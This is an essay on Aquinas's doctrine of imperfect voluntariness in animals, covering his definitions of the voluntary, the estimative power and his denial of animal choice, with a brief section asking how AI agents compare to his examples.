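# Imperfect Voluntariness in Aquinas: Can the Category He Made for Animals Describe AI Behavior?

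## What did Aquinas mean by a voluntary act?

Imperfect voluntariness is the voluntariness that Thomas Aquinas attributed to non-human animals. A dog that runs to its food perceives the food and goes to it of its own accord, so on his account the dog acts voluntarily. But the dog does not understand the food as a goal or running as a way to reach it, so Aquinas considered its act voluntary only to a lesser degree and did not think it deserved praise or blame. He reserved full voluntariness for beings with reason. The doctrine depends on his general account of what makes any act voluntary.

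Aquinas (1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris and Italy. He spent much of his career working out how far Aristotle's philosophy agrees with Christian doctrine. His best-known book, the *Summa Theologiae*, is a survey of theology for students. According to *Introduction to Saint Thomas Aquinas*, he worked on it from 1266 to 1272 and left it unfinished. The book has three parts, and the second is divided into two halves, so "I-II q. 6 a. 1" means the first half of the second part, question 6, article 1. In each article, Aquinas settles a single point by listing objections, quoting an authority on the other side, giving his own answer, and then replying to the objections. Some of his most useful remarks on voluntariness come in those replies.

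The second part of the *Summa* deals with human beings as the source of their own actions. Aquinas begins it with a question on the purpose of human life, *Man's Ultimate End*. There he separates human acts, which a person is master of through reason and will, from things a person merely does, such as stroking his beard while thinking about something else. Five questions later, in *Of The Voluntary And The Involuntary*, he turns to the acts by which people gain or miss happiness. Only voluntary acts are properly human, so he has to define "voluntary." His interest is moral, and he considers animals in the second article, once he has a definition to apply to them.

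### Ends, means and appetite

An end is what an action is for, and a means is what the agent does or uses to reach it. When a crew throws cargo overboard in a storm, the ship's safety is the end and throwing the cargo is the means. Aquinas considers the objection that an end cannot cause an action because it arrives only when the action is over. He replies that the end comes last in execution but first in intention. The crew reach safety last, but they throw the cargo because they already want safety. One end can serve another, but Aquinas denies that such a series can go on forever, because without an ultimate end nobody would want anything, and without a first step nobody would begin to act.

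He also holds that every agent acts for an end, including agents with no mind. He argues that an agent would not produce one effect rather than another unless it tended toward that effect. Fire, for example, tends to heat and not to cool. So "acting for an end," as he uses it, does not require having a purpose in mind.

Aquinas uses "appetite" just as broadly, for any inclination toward something. In his question on love, *The passions of the soul in particular*, he sorts appetites by whose apprehension they follow and whether they follow it freely. The three examples that fit this scheme best, a stone, a sheep and a person, come from his discussion of free will in the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*.

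For Aquinas, a falling stone has natural appetite. In the physics he learned from Aristotle, it moves toward a definite place, the centre, without knowing about it. The knowledge behind the movement belongs to God, who gave heavy things their nature. Aquinas even describes the stone's weight as a sort of "natural love". Modern physics explains the fall without a destination, but the stone still serves as the limiting case of a thing that moves in a regular direction with no awareness.

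A sheep that runs when it sees a wolf acts from sensitive appetite, the inclination that follows what the senses perceive. The sheep itself apprehends the wolf and even judges, in Aquinas's sense, that the wolf is something to avoid, but this judgment comes from natural instinct and the inclination necessarily follows.

A person has will, which Aquinas defines as rational appetite. Someone who meets the wolf may run, climb a tree, or stay to protect the flock. The person compares these options, and because reason can reach opposite conclusions in uncertain matters, the inclination that follows is free. People also have the lower appetites. They fall as stones do and feel fear as sheep do, although the human sensitive appetite "has a certain share of liberty" to the extent that it obeys reason.

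Aquinas had already made this division in an earlier book, the *Summa contra Gentiles*. In the chapter *That Subsistent Intelligences are Voluntary Agents*, he starts from the claim that all things crave what is good, then assigns one form of craving to things without cognition, another to things with senses and a third to things with intellect.

### The definition

Aquinas defines a voluntary act in I-II q. 6 a. 1, again starting with a stone. When someone throws the stone upward, the principle, or source, of its movement is outside it. When the stone falls, the principle is within it. If an internal principle were enough to make a movement voluntary, falling stones would move voluntarily.

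To exclude things like a falling stone, Aquinas uses the claim that every agent acts for an end. The stone contains the source of its movement, but not the source of its movement *toward an end*, because whatever gave the stone its nature also settled where it would go. To have that second source in itself, a thing must know something of the end. Aquinas says that things with such knowledge move themselves, and that things without it are directed by something else. An act is voluntary, then, when its source lies within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. He does not say in this article how much knowledge is enough, and the word "some" allows him, one article later, to speak of degrees.

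The first condition is easier to meet than it may appear. The objectors point out that desirable things outside us set our appetites going, that every new movement in an animal has an outside trigger, and that on Christian teaching God moves everything. Aquinas accepts all three points but replies that the inner principle of a voluntary act need not be a *first* principle. When a lion sees a stag coming toward it, the sight rouses its appetite and it goes for the stag. The stag set this off, but the movement comes from the lion's own senses and appetite. The same is true when heat or cold alters an animal's body and so stirs up a desire. In his view, even God's action on the will leaves the act voluntary, because God moves each thing according to its nature, and the will's nature is to act from its own inclination. So an inclination can have a long history of outside causes and still be the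 agent's own.

Aquinas seems to give conflicting answers about whether animals move themselves to their ends. In I-II, q. 1 a. 2, he distinguishes a person, who moves himself to an end, from an arrow, which reaches its target because the archer sends it there. He groups everything that lacks reason, including animals, with the arrow, and says that they tend to their ends as though something else moved them. He notes that animals, unlike stones, apprehend what they pursue, but he still classes them together because only a being with the concept of an end can order anything toward one. Yet in q. 6 a. 1 he says that whatever knows its end moves itself, and in a. 2 he allows that animals have some knowledge of their ends, which seems to imply that they move themselves.

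The likeliest answer is that he is measuring different things. In the earlier passage he asks who does the directing, and the sheep has never settled that safety is worth seeking. In the later one he asks whether the movement passes through the mover's own knowledge and desire, and in the sheep it does. *Treatise on Action*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, reconciles the texts by ranking four kinds of motion:

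- violent motion, from a source outside the thing and without any inclination in it;
- natural motion, from an inclination within but without cognition, as in plants and falling bodies;
- the motion of an animal that moves itself to an end, though not to it *as* an end;
- the motion of a person who moves himself to an end as an end.

This is a fair summary of question 6. Aquinas is a little more generous to animals there than in question 1, where he compares the whole of non-rational nature to an instrument that God uses.

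### Force and ignorance

By this definition, an act done under force is not voluntary, because its principle lies outside the agent. An act done through a certain kind of ignorance is not voluntary either, because the agent does not know what he is doing.

Aquinas defines force, or "violence", as a movement that comes from outside and to which the one moved contributes nothing. A stone thrown upward suffers violence, and so does a man dragged along the ground. Force can stop a person's limbs from carrying out what he wills, but it cannot produce the act of will itself, because that act is an inclination from within, and a willing imposed against one's inclination would be a contradiction. Someone who consents to being acted on does not suffer violence, even if he does nothing outwardly.

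Aquinas treats fear differently, concluding that what people do from fear is voluntary simply speaking and involuntary only in a certain respect. The sailors do not want to lose the cargo, considered in the abstract, but in this storm they want to throw it overboard, and they do. Strong desire does not make an act involuntary at all, since it inclines the will toward the thing desired. The man who gives in to temptation acts against what he resolved earlier, but not against what he wants now. The exception is a desire so violent that it destroys the power of knowing, because the second condition is then not met.

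For Aquinas, whether ignorance makes an act involuntary depends on how the ignorance relates to the agent's will. An archer takes proper precautions, shoots, and kills a passer-by whom he could not have known was on the road. He would not have shot had he known. His ignorance came before any act of will and caused the act, so the killing is involuntary. In another case, a hunter who wants his enemy dead shoots at what he thinks is a stag and kills the enemy. He did not will that killing, since he did not know of it, but it was not against his will either. Aquinas calls the act non-voluntary, which is weaker than involuntary.

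The remaining kind is ignorance that is itself voluntary. A man may avoid finding something out so that he will have an excuse, or he may neglect to learn what he ought to know. Unlike the archer, he is not excused in either case. The test is whether he could and ought to have known. Aquinas applies a parallel test to omissions: the loss of a ship is the helmsman's doing if he was able to steer and had charge of the helm, but not otherwise.

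In all these cases the agent is a person who knows what ends are but lacks some fact about the situation. The stone's fall, by contrast, is a natural movement, not an involuntary act that ignorance excuses, so the question of pardon does not come up.

### Where the definition came from

Aquinas cites three authorities for the view that a voluntary act requires knowledge and a source within the agent, and the same three for the view that animals share in voluntary action. The first is Aristotle, who discusses voluntary acts in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* because people praise and blame them and pardon involuntary ones, so students of virtue and lawmakers need to tell the two apart. He says involuntary acts come about by compulsion or through ignorance. In the next chapter he adds that children and the lower animals share in voluntary action but not in choice.

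The second authority appears in the *Summa* as Gregory of Nyssa, a famous Church Father, but the words come from *On Human Nature*, a treatise that Nemesius, bishop of Emesa in Syria, wrote around the end of the fourth century. Tieleman (2021) explains in *The Use of Aristotle's Biology in Nemesius' On Human Nature* that medieval readers credited the book to Gregory because so learned a work seemed to call for a better-known author. Tieleman also notes that its account of human autonomy draws largely on the early chapters of the same third book of the *Ethics*.

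The third witness is John Damascene, an eighth-century theologian. His chapter *Concerning what is Voluntary and what is Involuntary* follows Nemesius closely, as the notes in the modern edition show. It includes the cargo thrown overboard and an example much like Aquinas's archer, in which a man at a shooting range kills his own father, who happens to be passing. It also includes the claim that children and irrational creatures act voluntarily without choosing. The two later witnesses took most of their account from Aristotle, so the agreement of all three is weaker support than it appears.

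Aquinas changed what an agent must know to act voluntarily. Damascene defines the voluntary agent as one who knows each circumstance of the act: who is acting, on whom, with what instrument, where, when, how and why. It is hard to see how a sheep could meet that condition, and Damascene does not explain how his irrational creatures do. Aquinas asks for some knowledge of the end, which an animal might have in part. This gives him room to argue for what his predecessors had mostly asserted.

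### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and tools and takes a series of steps toward the goal with little human direction. In late 2026 its core is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text and then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Other software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as a web search or a change to a file, and returns the results to the model so it can produce the next step. An agent asked to repair a faulty program may read the files, run tests, try one repair, drop it and try another, without anyone directing any of these steps. It is not obvious which of Aquinas's examples an agent most resembles. The user supplies the goal and the developer shaped the system's tendencies, which recalls the archer and the arrow. The steps vary with what the system detects along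 the way, as a sheep's flight varies with the movements of the wolf. The text it generates often sets out a plan and compares ways of carrying it out, which for Aquinas only a being with reason can do. To tell which likeness is more than superficial, we have to ask what Aquinas asked about the stone, namely whether the source of the system's movement lies within it and whether it has any knowledge of the end.

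## How can an animal act voluntarily without a will?

Aquinas's definition of a voluntary act does not mention the will. But the Latin *voluntarium*, "voluntary", comes from *voluntas*, "will", and Aquinas thinks that only beings with reason have a will. He addresses this problem in the next article, *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* (I-II q. 6 a. 2).

### The objections

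The objectors give three arguments that nothing an animal does is voluntary. Animals have no will, because the will belongs to reason. They are not masters of their acts, since John Damascene wrote that "they act not; rather are they acted upon". And they deserve neither praise nor blame, whereas Damascene wrote that voluntary acts lead to one or the other.

The objectors cite Damascene on praise and blame, but in the same chapter he counts irrational creatures among voluntary agents. Aquinas relies on Damascene as an authority, so he cannot drop either view.

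Aquinas agrees with the objectors that animals have no will, no mastery of their acts and no claim to praise, but he still holds that animals act voluntarily. The objectors describe a complete voluntary act and assume that anything less is not voluntary at all.

### What a lion knows about a stag

The definition requires knowledge of an end, which Aquinas divides into perfect and imperfect to allow for a lesser kind of voluntariness. "Perfect" here has its older sense of "complete", so an animal with imperfect knowledge of its end is not defective.

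The lion in the previous article sees a stag and goes for it. A human hunter after the same stag also apprehends it, but he knows it as an end as well. He understands that he is walking and waiting all day in order to get the stag, and he can ask whether it is worth the trouble. He also knows how his acts relate to that end, so he can compare creeping up from downwind with setting a trap as ways of getting a stag. On Aquinas's account, the lion only apprehends the stag. It may creep up from downwind as skilfully as the hunter does, but it does not understand creeping as a way of getting stags.

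Daniel De Haan, a philosopher at Oxford, sets these out as three separate criteria in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* (2019) and holds that animals meet only the first. The other two are hard to separate, because seeing the stag as a goal already involves seeing it as something for whose sake one does other things, and Aquinas names both together. Still, an animal might meet part of the third without the second. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food seems to know something about how an act relates to a result. De Haan replies that the animal has become attuned to the fact that the act and the result go together, without understanding that one is *for* the other. The distinction makes sense, but it will be hard to test, because an animal could often behave the same way in either case.

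Aquinas then matches each kind of knowledge with a kind of voluntariness. Someone who knows an end completely can deliberate about it and about the means, and can then pursue it or not. Aquinas calls this perfect voluntariness. An agent that merely apprehends the end moves toward it at once, without deliberating. He calls this imperfect voluntariness, the only kind that animals have.

### The sheep and the wolf

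The article gives no example of imperfect knowledge. Aquinas says only that animals have it through their senses and their "natural estimative power". He explains that power in the first part of the *Summa*, in the article *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished* (I q. 78 a. 4), where he works out what an animal must be able to do to stay alive. His example is a sheep that sees a wolf coming.

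The sheep's eyes take in a colour and a shape, and its ears may take in a growl. An inner sense, which Aquinas calls the common sense, brings together what the separate senses deliver. He argues that animals must have this power because they can tell white from sweet, which neither sight nor taste can do alone. Another inner power, imagination, stores what the senses have received. Without it an animal would never go looking for something that was out of sight. Aquinas thinks receiving and storing need different powers, and he points to moist things, which receive impressions easily but retain them badly.

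Aquinas says the powers listed so far would be enough if animals sought and avoided only what was pleasant or unpleasant to the senses. But a sheep flees a wolf as a natural enemy, not because it dislikes the wolf's colour or shape. A bird collects straw because it is useful for a nest, although straw gives the bird's senses no pleasure. Animals must therefore perceive features of things that the outer senses do not. Aquinas calls these features "intentions". An intention here is what a thing amounts to for the animal, such as something harmful or useful, and not a purpose. The estimative power perceives intentions, and memory keeps them.

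Aquinas took both the word and the example of the sheep from Avicenna (980–1037), the Persian philosopher whose book on the soul was widely read in Latin. In *Why is the Sheep Afraid of the Wolf?*, Perler asks where the wolf's harmfulness is. Avicenna put it in the wolf, bound up with its colour and shape. But a wolf is not hostile to everything, and it may be gentle with other wolves. Perler concludes that the harmfulness must be relational, meaning that the wolf really is harmful, but to sheep. This fits Aquinas's claim that the sheep flees the wolf as an enemy of its nature.

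John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan philosopher of the next generation, doubted that there was any such feature to perceive. If a miracle made a sheep look and sound exactly like a wolf but left it peaceful, a lamb would still run from it. Since there is no hostility to detect, Scotus argued, the colours, shapes and sounds must be enough to explain the lamb's fear. Perler answers on Avicenna's behalf that the lamb is deceived. It perceives an apparent harmfulness, and would lose its fear if it spent longer with the disguised sheep. This reply is possible, but it weakens the case for a special feature in the wolf, because a mere appearance now has the same effect. Aquinas can give up that feature more easily than the claim that the sheep registers the wolf *as* harmful. If the lamb's fear came from colours and sounds alone, much less in its apprehension would count as knowledge.

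People also perceive what is harmful or useful, but Aquinas thinks they do so partly by comparing one case with another, while other animals do so by natural instinct. He calls the human power the cogitative power, or "particular reason." In *De veritate* ("On Truth"), a collection of disputed questions from the late 1250s, he says that animals have a "natural prudence" but do not know the basis of their own judgments. He adds that they can learn: an animal that remembers blows or kindness comes to regard someone as an enemy or a friend, and trainers make use of this. The animal still cannot examine the estimate it has formed.

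The bird is a harder case than the sheep because "useful" is a word about means and ends. If the bird registers straw as useful for building, it seems to know how a means relates to an end, and Aquinas denies that it does. His answer is in a passage of *De veritate* that Perler quotes, where he says that the sensitive appetite tends toward this useful thing or that pleasant thing, and not toward usefulness or pleasure as such. So the bird registers the straw as a thing to pick up, and it can collect the right material without seeing that the straw is a means to a nest. Likewise, the sheep fears this wolf without having any idea of danger.

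Once the sheep has estimated that the wolf is harmful, it feels fear. Aquinas places fear in the irascible appetite, the part of the sensitive appetite that responds to what is hard to gain or hard to escape. The other part, the concupiscible appetite, responds to what is pleasant or painful. Perler points out that this fear is more than a reflex like a blink or a hiccup, because it is about something: the sheep fears the wolf as harmful. The sheep runs because it has taken the wolf to be harmful, so its flight, unlike a stone's fall, meets the definition of a voluntary act.

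### Why the animal moves "at once"

In the last step, the sheep runs at once. Aquinas explains why in another article from the first part of the *Summa*, *Whether the irascible and concupiscible appetites obey reason?* (I q. 81 a. 3). The sheep flees as soon as it fears the wolf "because it has no superior counteracting appetite". A person has one, and "awaits the command of the will".

Perler imagines a hiker resting among sheep in the Swiss Alps when a wolf appears. The hiker and the sheep all run, but on Aquinas's account reason could have intervened in the hiker at two points. First, it could have changed the fear itself. The hiker might have looked again and seen that the animal was an Irish wolfhound, or that it was on a leash. Aquinas says that anyone can notice in himself how general considerations calm or stir up anger and fear. Perler adds that this takes time and does not always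 work. Second, reason could have intervened between the fear and the running. A frightened hiker can stand still, because in a person the lower appetite does not move the body unless the will consents.

Neither is possible for the sheep, because it has no general considerations to set against its fear and no higher appetite to withhold consent. Its estimate leads to fear, which leads it to flee.

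So "at once" seems to refer to a missing step, not to speed. A cat may wait an hour at a mousehole, but if its estimate and appetite lead it to wait, then in Aquinas's sense it moves at once the whole time. A person may act very quickly and still have consented.

Aquinas says that a person driven out of his mind by anger or desire follows his passion by necessity, as an animal does, because he no longer has the use of reason. In a milder case, De Haan says, most people who stumbled on a wolf or a grizzly bear would bolt much as the sheep does. He concludes that the sheep is a poor model for animal behaviour in general, because it is reacting to a sudden threat, whereas the wolf is hunting, perhaps in a pack, and trying to take its prey by surprise.

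A hunting wolf moves at once in the sense that no will has to consent, but plainly not in the sense that each kind of stimulus sets off one fixed response. In the article on the appetites, Aquinas gives the weaker reason, that animals lack a higher appetite. Elsewhere, above all when he argues that animals do not choose, he makes the stronger claim that nature has settled their judgment on one course. Imperfect voluntariness needs only the weaker claim, since an animal could have a wide range of responses and still never deliberate about which to adopt.

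A fleeing sheep cannot help running, but Aquinas still calls its flight voluntary. In reply to the objection about mastery, he says that people are masters of their acts because they deliberate, and that animals are not voluntary agents in that sense. But his definition of the voluntary does not require mastery, so an act can meet it even when the agent could not have done anything else.

### Is it the same voluntariness?

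Aquinas considers the objection that nothing can be voluntary without a will. He replies that "voluntary" derives from the word for will but can extend to creatures that have some share in will "by way of likeness thereto". Animals have this likeness, in his view, because they too move toward an end through some kind of knowledge. Anyone who wanted to extend the word to machines would first have to find that likeness in them.

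Aquinas had earlier explained the word "voluntary" differently. In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, an article of *De veritate*, he says that Aristotle called animals voluntary because their acts are the opposite of forced, not because of any agreement with the will. There the word means only that animals act of their own accord. About a decade later, in the *Summa*, Aquinas bases the word on a *convenientia*, or agreement, with the will. He had used a form of the same Latin word in *De veritate* to deny that connection.

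Aquinas may have changed his mind, but he is also answering different objections. The objection in *De veritate* is that animals must have free choice because they act voluntarily, so it helps him to make "voluntary" mean as little as possible. It helps him to make the word mean more in the *Summa*, where the objection is that animals cannot act voluntarily because they have no will. The earlier article already contains material for the later view, since it allows animals "a certain likeness of reason" and a sort of conditional freedom, in that they act if they judge that they should and otherwise do not.

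Animals and people may share one property, which animals have to a lesser degree, or they may share only the name "voluntary." Sharing only a name is unlikely, because a single definition covers a sheep's flight and a person's decision, whereas river banks and savings banks have no definition in common. Aquinas's treatment of freedom also suggests a shared property. He says that animals have a likeness of free choice but refuses to say that they have free choice in any way. Yet he grants them voluntariness itself, in an imperfect form. A likeness is enough for voluntariness but not for free choice because only free choice requires that an agent's judgment be in its own power.

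Some of Aquinas's language suggests a scale of voluntariness. In the article that defines the voluntary, he says that it is found in human acts *maxime*, "most of all", which implies that other acts have less of it. Berquist, in *The Voluntary in Animals and Acts of Omission*, also holds that voluntariness comes in degrees. *voluntary action*, a teaching outline on question 6, states that animals' actions are voluntary and that the kinds of voluntary action differ with the kind of knowledge involved. Speaking of kinds seems safer than speaking of degrees, because a scale normally has points in between, and it is hard to see what would lie between apprehending a stag and knowing it as an end. Sharper eyes and a longer memory would help a lion catch more stags, but on Aquinas's account they would not bring it any closer to knowing a stag as an end.

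Another remark in question 6 counts against a simple scale. Discussing people whom desire has driven mad, Aquinas says in the seventh article that where there is no use of reason, there is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Taken strictly, this contradicts what he said about animals in the second article. The contradiction disappears if he is now using "voluntary" in its full sense, the sense that applies to human acts. But then the full sense is the primary one, and the word applies to animals by extension. Philosophers call a word analogical when it has a central case and applies to other cases, truly but less fully, because of how they relate to the central one.

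De Haan reads Aquinas this way, against what he calls the standard interpretation. In this part of the *Summa*, Aquinas discusses elements of human action such as enjoyment, intention, choice and consent, and regularly asks whether animals have them too. On the standard interpretation, the answer is always no, and a single natural instinct accounts for everything that animals do. De Haan thinks that each article that asks this question introduces a distinct animal version. His abstract describes these as "analogous nonrational and imperfectly voluntary forms" of the human ones. He wants to understand them in their own right, not as human abilities with something taken away. He admits that he lacks the space to prove this reading from the texts, and that Aquinas's own qualifiers, such as "imperfect", are only placeholders for a theory that nobody has yet worked out.

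Perler is closer to the interpretation that De Haan rejects. He says that a dog running to its master only looks as if it were deciding to, and that in Aquinas's view it is on a one-way road from apprehension to passion to behaviour. But Perler is writing about the passions and freedom, not voluntariness, and behaviour produced this way could still be imperfectly voluntary. In *Animal Rationality*, a study of Latin authors from about 1250 to 1350, Oelze (2018) finds that medieval philosophers largely agreed that animals have cognition but argued about what kind. He accepts that there is "more than a grain of truth" in the common view that they regarded it as a deficient version of human cognition, but thinks that this view misses how much they disagreed.

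If imperfect voluntariness were a low point on a scale, an animal's acts would become slightly more voluntary with each new skill, such as taking a detour or using a tool. If De Haan's analogical reading is right, an animal could become far more flexible and inventive while its acts remained voluntary in the same imperfect way, because it would still not know its end as an end. This reading fits Aquinas's words better, but it makes his claim harder to refute by observing animals.

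## Why does Aquinas deny that animals choose?

On Aquinas's definition, an act can be voluntary without being chosen. Aristotle had said that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. Aquinas's main explanation of what they lack is in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?* (I-II q. 13 a. 2). He defines choice there as taking one thing in preference to another, which requires several things that the agent could take. An agent does not choose if something in it has already settled which one it will take, even when other things are within reach.

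Aquinas thinks that animals cannot choose because nature fixes their sensitive appetite on "one particular thing". Nature also fixes the human will, but only on the good in general. People cannot help wanting what is good, but that desire does not settle whether to spend the evening eating or studying, so the will can choose among particular goods.

This difference in appetite rests on a difference in knowledge. In the question on man's ultimate end, Aquinas argues that only a being with intellect can grasp what is good in general, and that there can be no will without this grasp. Someone who has this general idea can compare any particular thing with it and find the thing good in one way and lacking in another. A feast is pleasant but unhealthy, and a fast is healthy but unpleasant, so neither compels the will. Only happiness itself, which has no drawback, draws the will by necessity. An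 animal has no general idea of good to compare the grass with, so it simply goes for what attracts it.

### The sheep's grass and the hound's third road

The objectors point out that a sheep eats one kind of grass and refuses another, which looks like taking one thing in preference to another. Aquinas agrees that the sheep prefers that grass, but says that its appetite naturally inclines to it. Once the sheep's senses or imagination present the grass, the sheep moves towards that alone, just as fire rises rather than sinks without choosing to. For Aquinas, then, a preference is a choice only if the appetite could have gone the other way, which an observer could not tell from a single meal.

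A harder case is the hound that tracks a stag to a crossroads. It sniffs at two of the three roads, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The objector says that the hound acts as though it were reasoning by exclusion: the stag took one of the three roads and did not take the first two, so it took the third. Philosophers know this ancient story as Chrysippus's dog, after the Greek Stoic. The objector also cites the skilful work of bees and spiders, and adds that prudence, which Aristotle ascribes to some animals, enables people to choose the right means.

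The hound takes the third road without sniffing it. If it had sniffed all three, scent would explain which road it took. Since it did not, something other than scent must have led it there, and the objector proposes an inference.

Aquinas can allow that the hound behaves as a reasoner would, because he attributes the order in its behaviour to God's reason. He starts from a principle in Aristotle's *Physics*, that a mover causes the movement of the thing it moves, and concludes that the mover's power shows in that movement. An arrow flies straight at the target as if it could steer, because the archer aimed it. Clocks and other machines that people build also move in an orderly way without having reason. Aquinas says that natural things stand to God's art as artificial things stand to human art, so hounds hunt in an orderly way because God gave them an inclination to do so. People call such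 animals prudent or sagacious, but in his view the animals do not reason or choose.

Aquinas sets out the limits of the comparison with the arrow in Question 24 of *De veritate*. An instrument in the strict sense, such as a carpenter's saw, receives no source of movement from whoever moves it. In a looser sense, anything that moves something else while itself being moved is an instrument, even if it has a source of movement within it. The human mind is God's instrument in this looser sense and is still free. A hound moves itself, so it too can be an instrument only in the looser sense. The arrow therefore illustrates only where the order in the hound's hunting comes from. A clock is a closer likeness in one respect, since its maker builds the order into its parts and can then leave it to run.

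Oelze distinguishes rational behaviour, such as picking the right means to an end, from the rational processes that may or may not produce it. Aquinas accepts that the hound's behaviour is rational in this sense but denies that a rational process produced it, and he does not say what process did. De Haan calls his reply "far too indeterminate to be adequate". An arrow keeps to its path whatever happens to the stag, but the hound's last move depends on its failure to smell the stag at the other two roads. A general inclination to hunt in an orderly way does not explain how that failure affects what the hound does next.

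De Haan thinks the hound's behavior can be explained without reasoning. He argues that we should not credit animals with this kind of inference as long as learned associations explain what they do. For example, the hound might have learned to lose interest in a road that has no scent, and if it were still eager to run, it would then take the only road left. Aquinas could accept such an account, since he thinks animals have memory and an estimative power, but he does not offer one.

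The analogy with the arrow also proves too much. Aquinas thinks that God gave human beings their nature and moves their wills, so the order in a human hunter's search must also reveal God's art. The analogy shows that order in a movement can come from a reason outside the thing that moves, but not that all the order in a hound's movements does. To show that, Aquinas needs some evidence that sets animals apart from people, and he gives it in the last sentence of his reply.

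### All swallows build alike

Aquinas thinks it is clear that animals act by natural judgment and do not deliberate, because those that share a nature always act in the same way and each species can do only a narrow range of things. His examples in *Question Twenty-Four* are swallows, which all build their nests alike, and bees, which are skilled only at making honeycombs. One of the arguments for human free choice in the same article starts from variation instead. Nature keeps to one course in most cases, but human acts vary a great deal, so nature cannot be their cause.

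Aquinas derives most of what he says about choice from his account of the senses and reason, but here he relies on observation. He infers from the similarity of swallows' nests that swallows do not each work out how to build, since they would then arrive at different designs, as human builders do. Anyone can compare the nests, and finding real variety within a species would weaken his argument.

Even if the observation were true, it would not prove that animals lack reason, because reasoners often act alike too. If a river has only one bridge, everyone who thinks about how to cross it will use the bridge. Aquinas also uses regularity in the Fifth Way, the last of his five arguments for the existence of God. As *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* (2024) explains, that argument starts from the fact that some things without intelligence act for an end, as shown by the constancy with which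 they act. There Aquinas already assumes that these things lack intelligence, and uses regularity only to show that they are directed to something. In the reply about the hound, he uses it to show that animals do not reason, which is a much stronger claim.

Aquinas's reply to an objection in *Question Twenty-Four* weakens the evidence he draws from swallows, which all build alike. The objector argues that human beings, being so near to God, ought to act as uniformly as the heavens move. Aquinas replies that a more perfect agent does keep more steadily to one manner of acting, but that its power extends to more effects. On this view, the sign of a lower nature is a narrow range of effects rather than a steady manner of acting. Bees, which can make only honeycombs, are therefore better evidence for him than swallows.

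His evidence is also about species, while his conclusion is about individuals. A sheep chooses only if that same sheep could have taken either of two grasses. Sheep in a flock might eat different grasses without choosing, because each was born with a different fixed taste. They might also all choose the same grass, so uniform behavior does not rule out choice.

Aquinas also accepts that blows and kindness change what an animal seeks or avoids. Two dogs may treat the same man differently if he has beaten only one of them. In *Whether there is free choice in beasts* he therefore makes a more careful claim, that an animal will respond in the same way to whatever appears to it in the same way, while a person can accept or refuse the very same thing. The two dogs fit this claim because the beatings changed how the man appears to one of them. But the claim is much harder to test, since no two animals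 have exactly the same past.

De Haan thinks it misleading to say that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one thing, and prefers to say that nature fixes it on a limited variety of goods within the animal's environment. This better describes a sheep, which grazes, drinks, looks after its lamb and runs from wolves. But if an animal's appetite extends to several goods, Aquinas needs another reason to deny that the animal chooses among them, and he had already given one in *De veritate*.

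### Judging one's own judgment

In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, Aquinas distinguishes three things in an act: knowledge, appetite and movement. Appetite follows knowledge, because an agent desires only what it takes to be good. Movement follows appetite unless something prevents it. So an agent that has no power over its judgment has no real power over its desire or movement.

This chain holds even when people want something they judge to be bad, because desire can conflict with what someone believes in general but not with the judgment on which he is about to act. Aquinas's example is a man who knows that fornication is wrong and wants to commit it anyway. He judges such acts wrong in general, but he also judges that this act is good for him now, and his desire follows that particular judgment.

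For a judgment to be in an agent's own power, Aquinas says, the agent must be able to judge that judgment. He holds that only reason can do this, because only reason reflects on its own act and knows how the things it judges are related. In *Question Twenty-Four* he traces this power to the perfect knowledge of ends that animals lack.

A hunter following a stag can ask whether he needs the meat, and give up the hunt if he does not. A lion chasing a stag may also change course, because the stag gets away or a slower one appears. On Aquinas's account, though, the lion has only made a new judgment about stags, without considering whether its earlier judgment was good. Changing course or learning from failure is therefore not enough for free choice.

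Aquinas compares an animal's judgments to a stone's fall. The source of the fall is inside the stone, but the stone does not move itself, because no part of it moves another. An animal does move itself, because it has parts that move other parts. But it does not determine its judgments and can only follow them, just as the stone does not determine its fall. Aquinas writes that a human being, by contrast, is "his own cause not only in moving but also in judging".

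Aquinas does grant animals a likeness of free choice, which includes what he calls an indifference of actions. A dog's power of movement, taken by itself, can carry it towards a stranger as readily as away from him, and this makes training possible. But once the dog is angry, he says, it must bark and attack. Its judgment determines its movements, and it does not control how it judges. He adds that even if animals had some freedom and some judgment, they would still not have freedom *of* judgment.

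Aquinas's test raises a problem about people. If a judgment is free because a further judgment can review it, the further judgment seems to need its own review. Dewan, in *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, discusses a related problem that David Gallagher raised. For a choice to be free, the will must control what the intellect considers, and this seems to require an endless series of acts of intellect and will.

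One possible answer is that a person only has to be able to review any of his judgments, without actually reviewing them all. People would still differ from animals, which cannot review even one. But this does not explain why a person stops reviewing where he does. Someone who doubts human freedom will say that temperament or upbringing stops him. In that case people would have a power that animals lack, but it would not give them the mastery over their acts that Aquinas derives from it.

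### Intention, consent and command

Aquinas also denies animals three other elements of a human act, at least in the full sense. In *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals?* he says that to intend is to tend towards something, as both an archer and his arrow do. Animals intend their food as the arrow intends its target, because instinct moves them to it. To intend in the full sense, an agent has to direct its own movement, or another's, to an end. An animal cannot do this, but it can still enjoy its food, because enjoyment means resting in an end, which does not require ordering one thing to another.

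Consent, in Aquinas's sense, is applying one's appetite to something to be done. In *Whether consent is to be found in irrational animals?*, he says that a stick can touch a stone, but only someone with the power to move the stick can apply it to the stone. An animal's appetite moves, but the animal lacks the power to apply it, so it cannot consent. It can still act, because the impulse of appetite is enough to produce an act. The same effect can have different causes, as when fire hardens bricks and cold hardens water.

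To command is to direct oneself or someone else to do something. In *Whether command belongs to irrational animals?* Aquinas says this requires reason. An animal has only an impulse, which comes from instinct.

De Haan's reading, that each article describes an animal version of the human step, fits some of these articles better than others. The article on intention supports him, since Aquinas says that animals intend in the way an arrow does. In the article on consent, Aquinas denies only that animals consent "properly speaking". The article on command fits De Haan's reading worst, because Aquinas says that animals cannot command "in any way". De Haan could reply that impulse is the animal's counterpart to command, but Aquinas treats impulse as a different thing and gives it a different name.

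### What separates perfect from imperfect voluntariness

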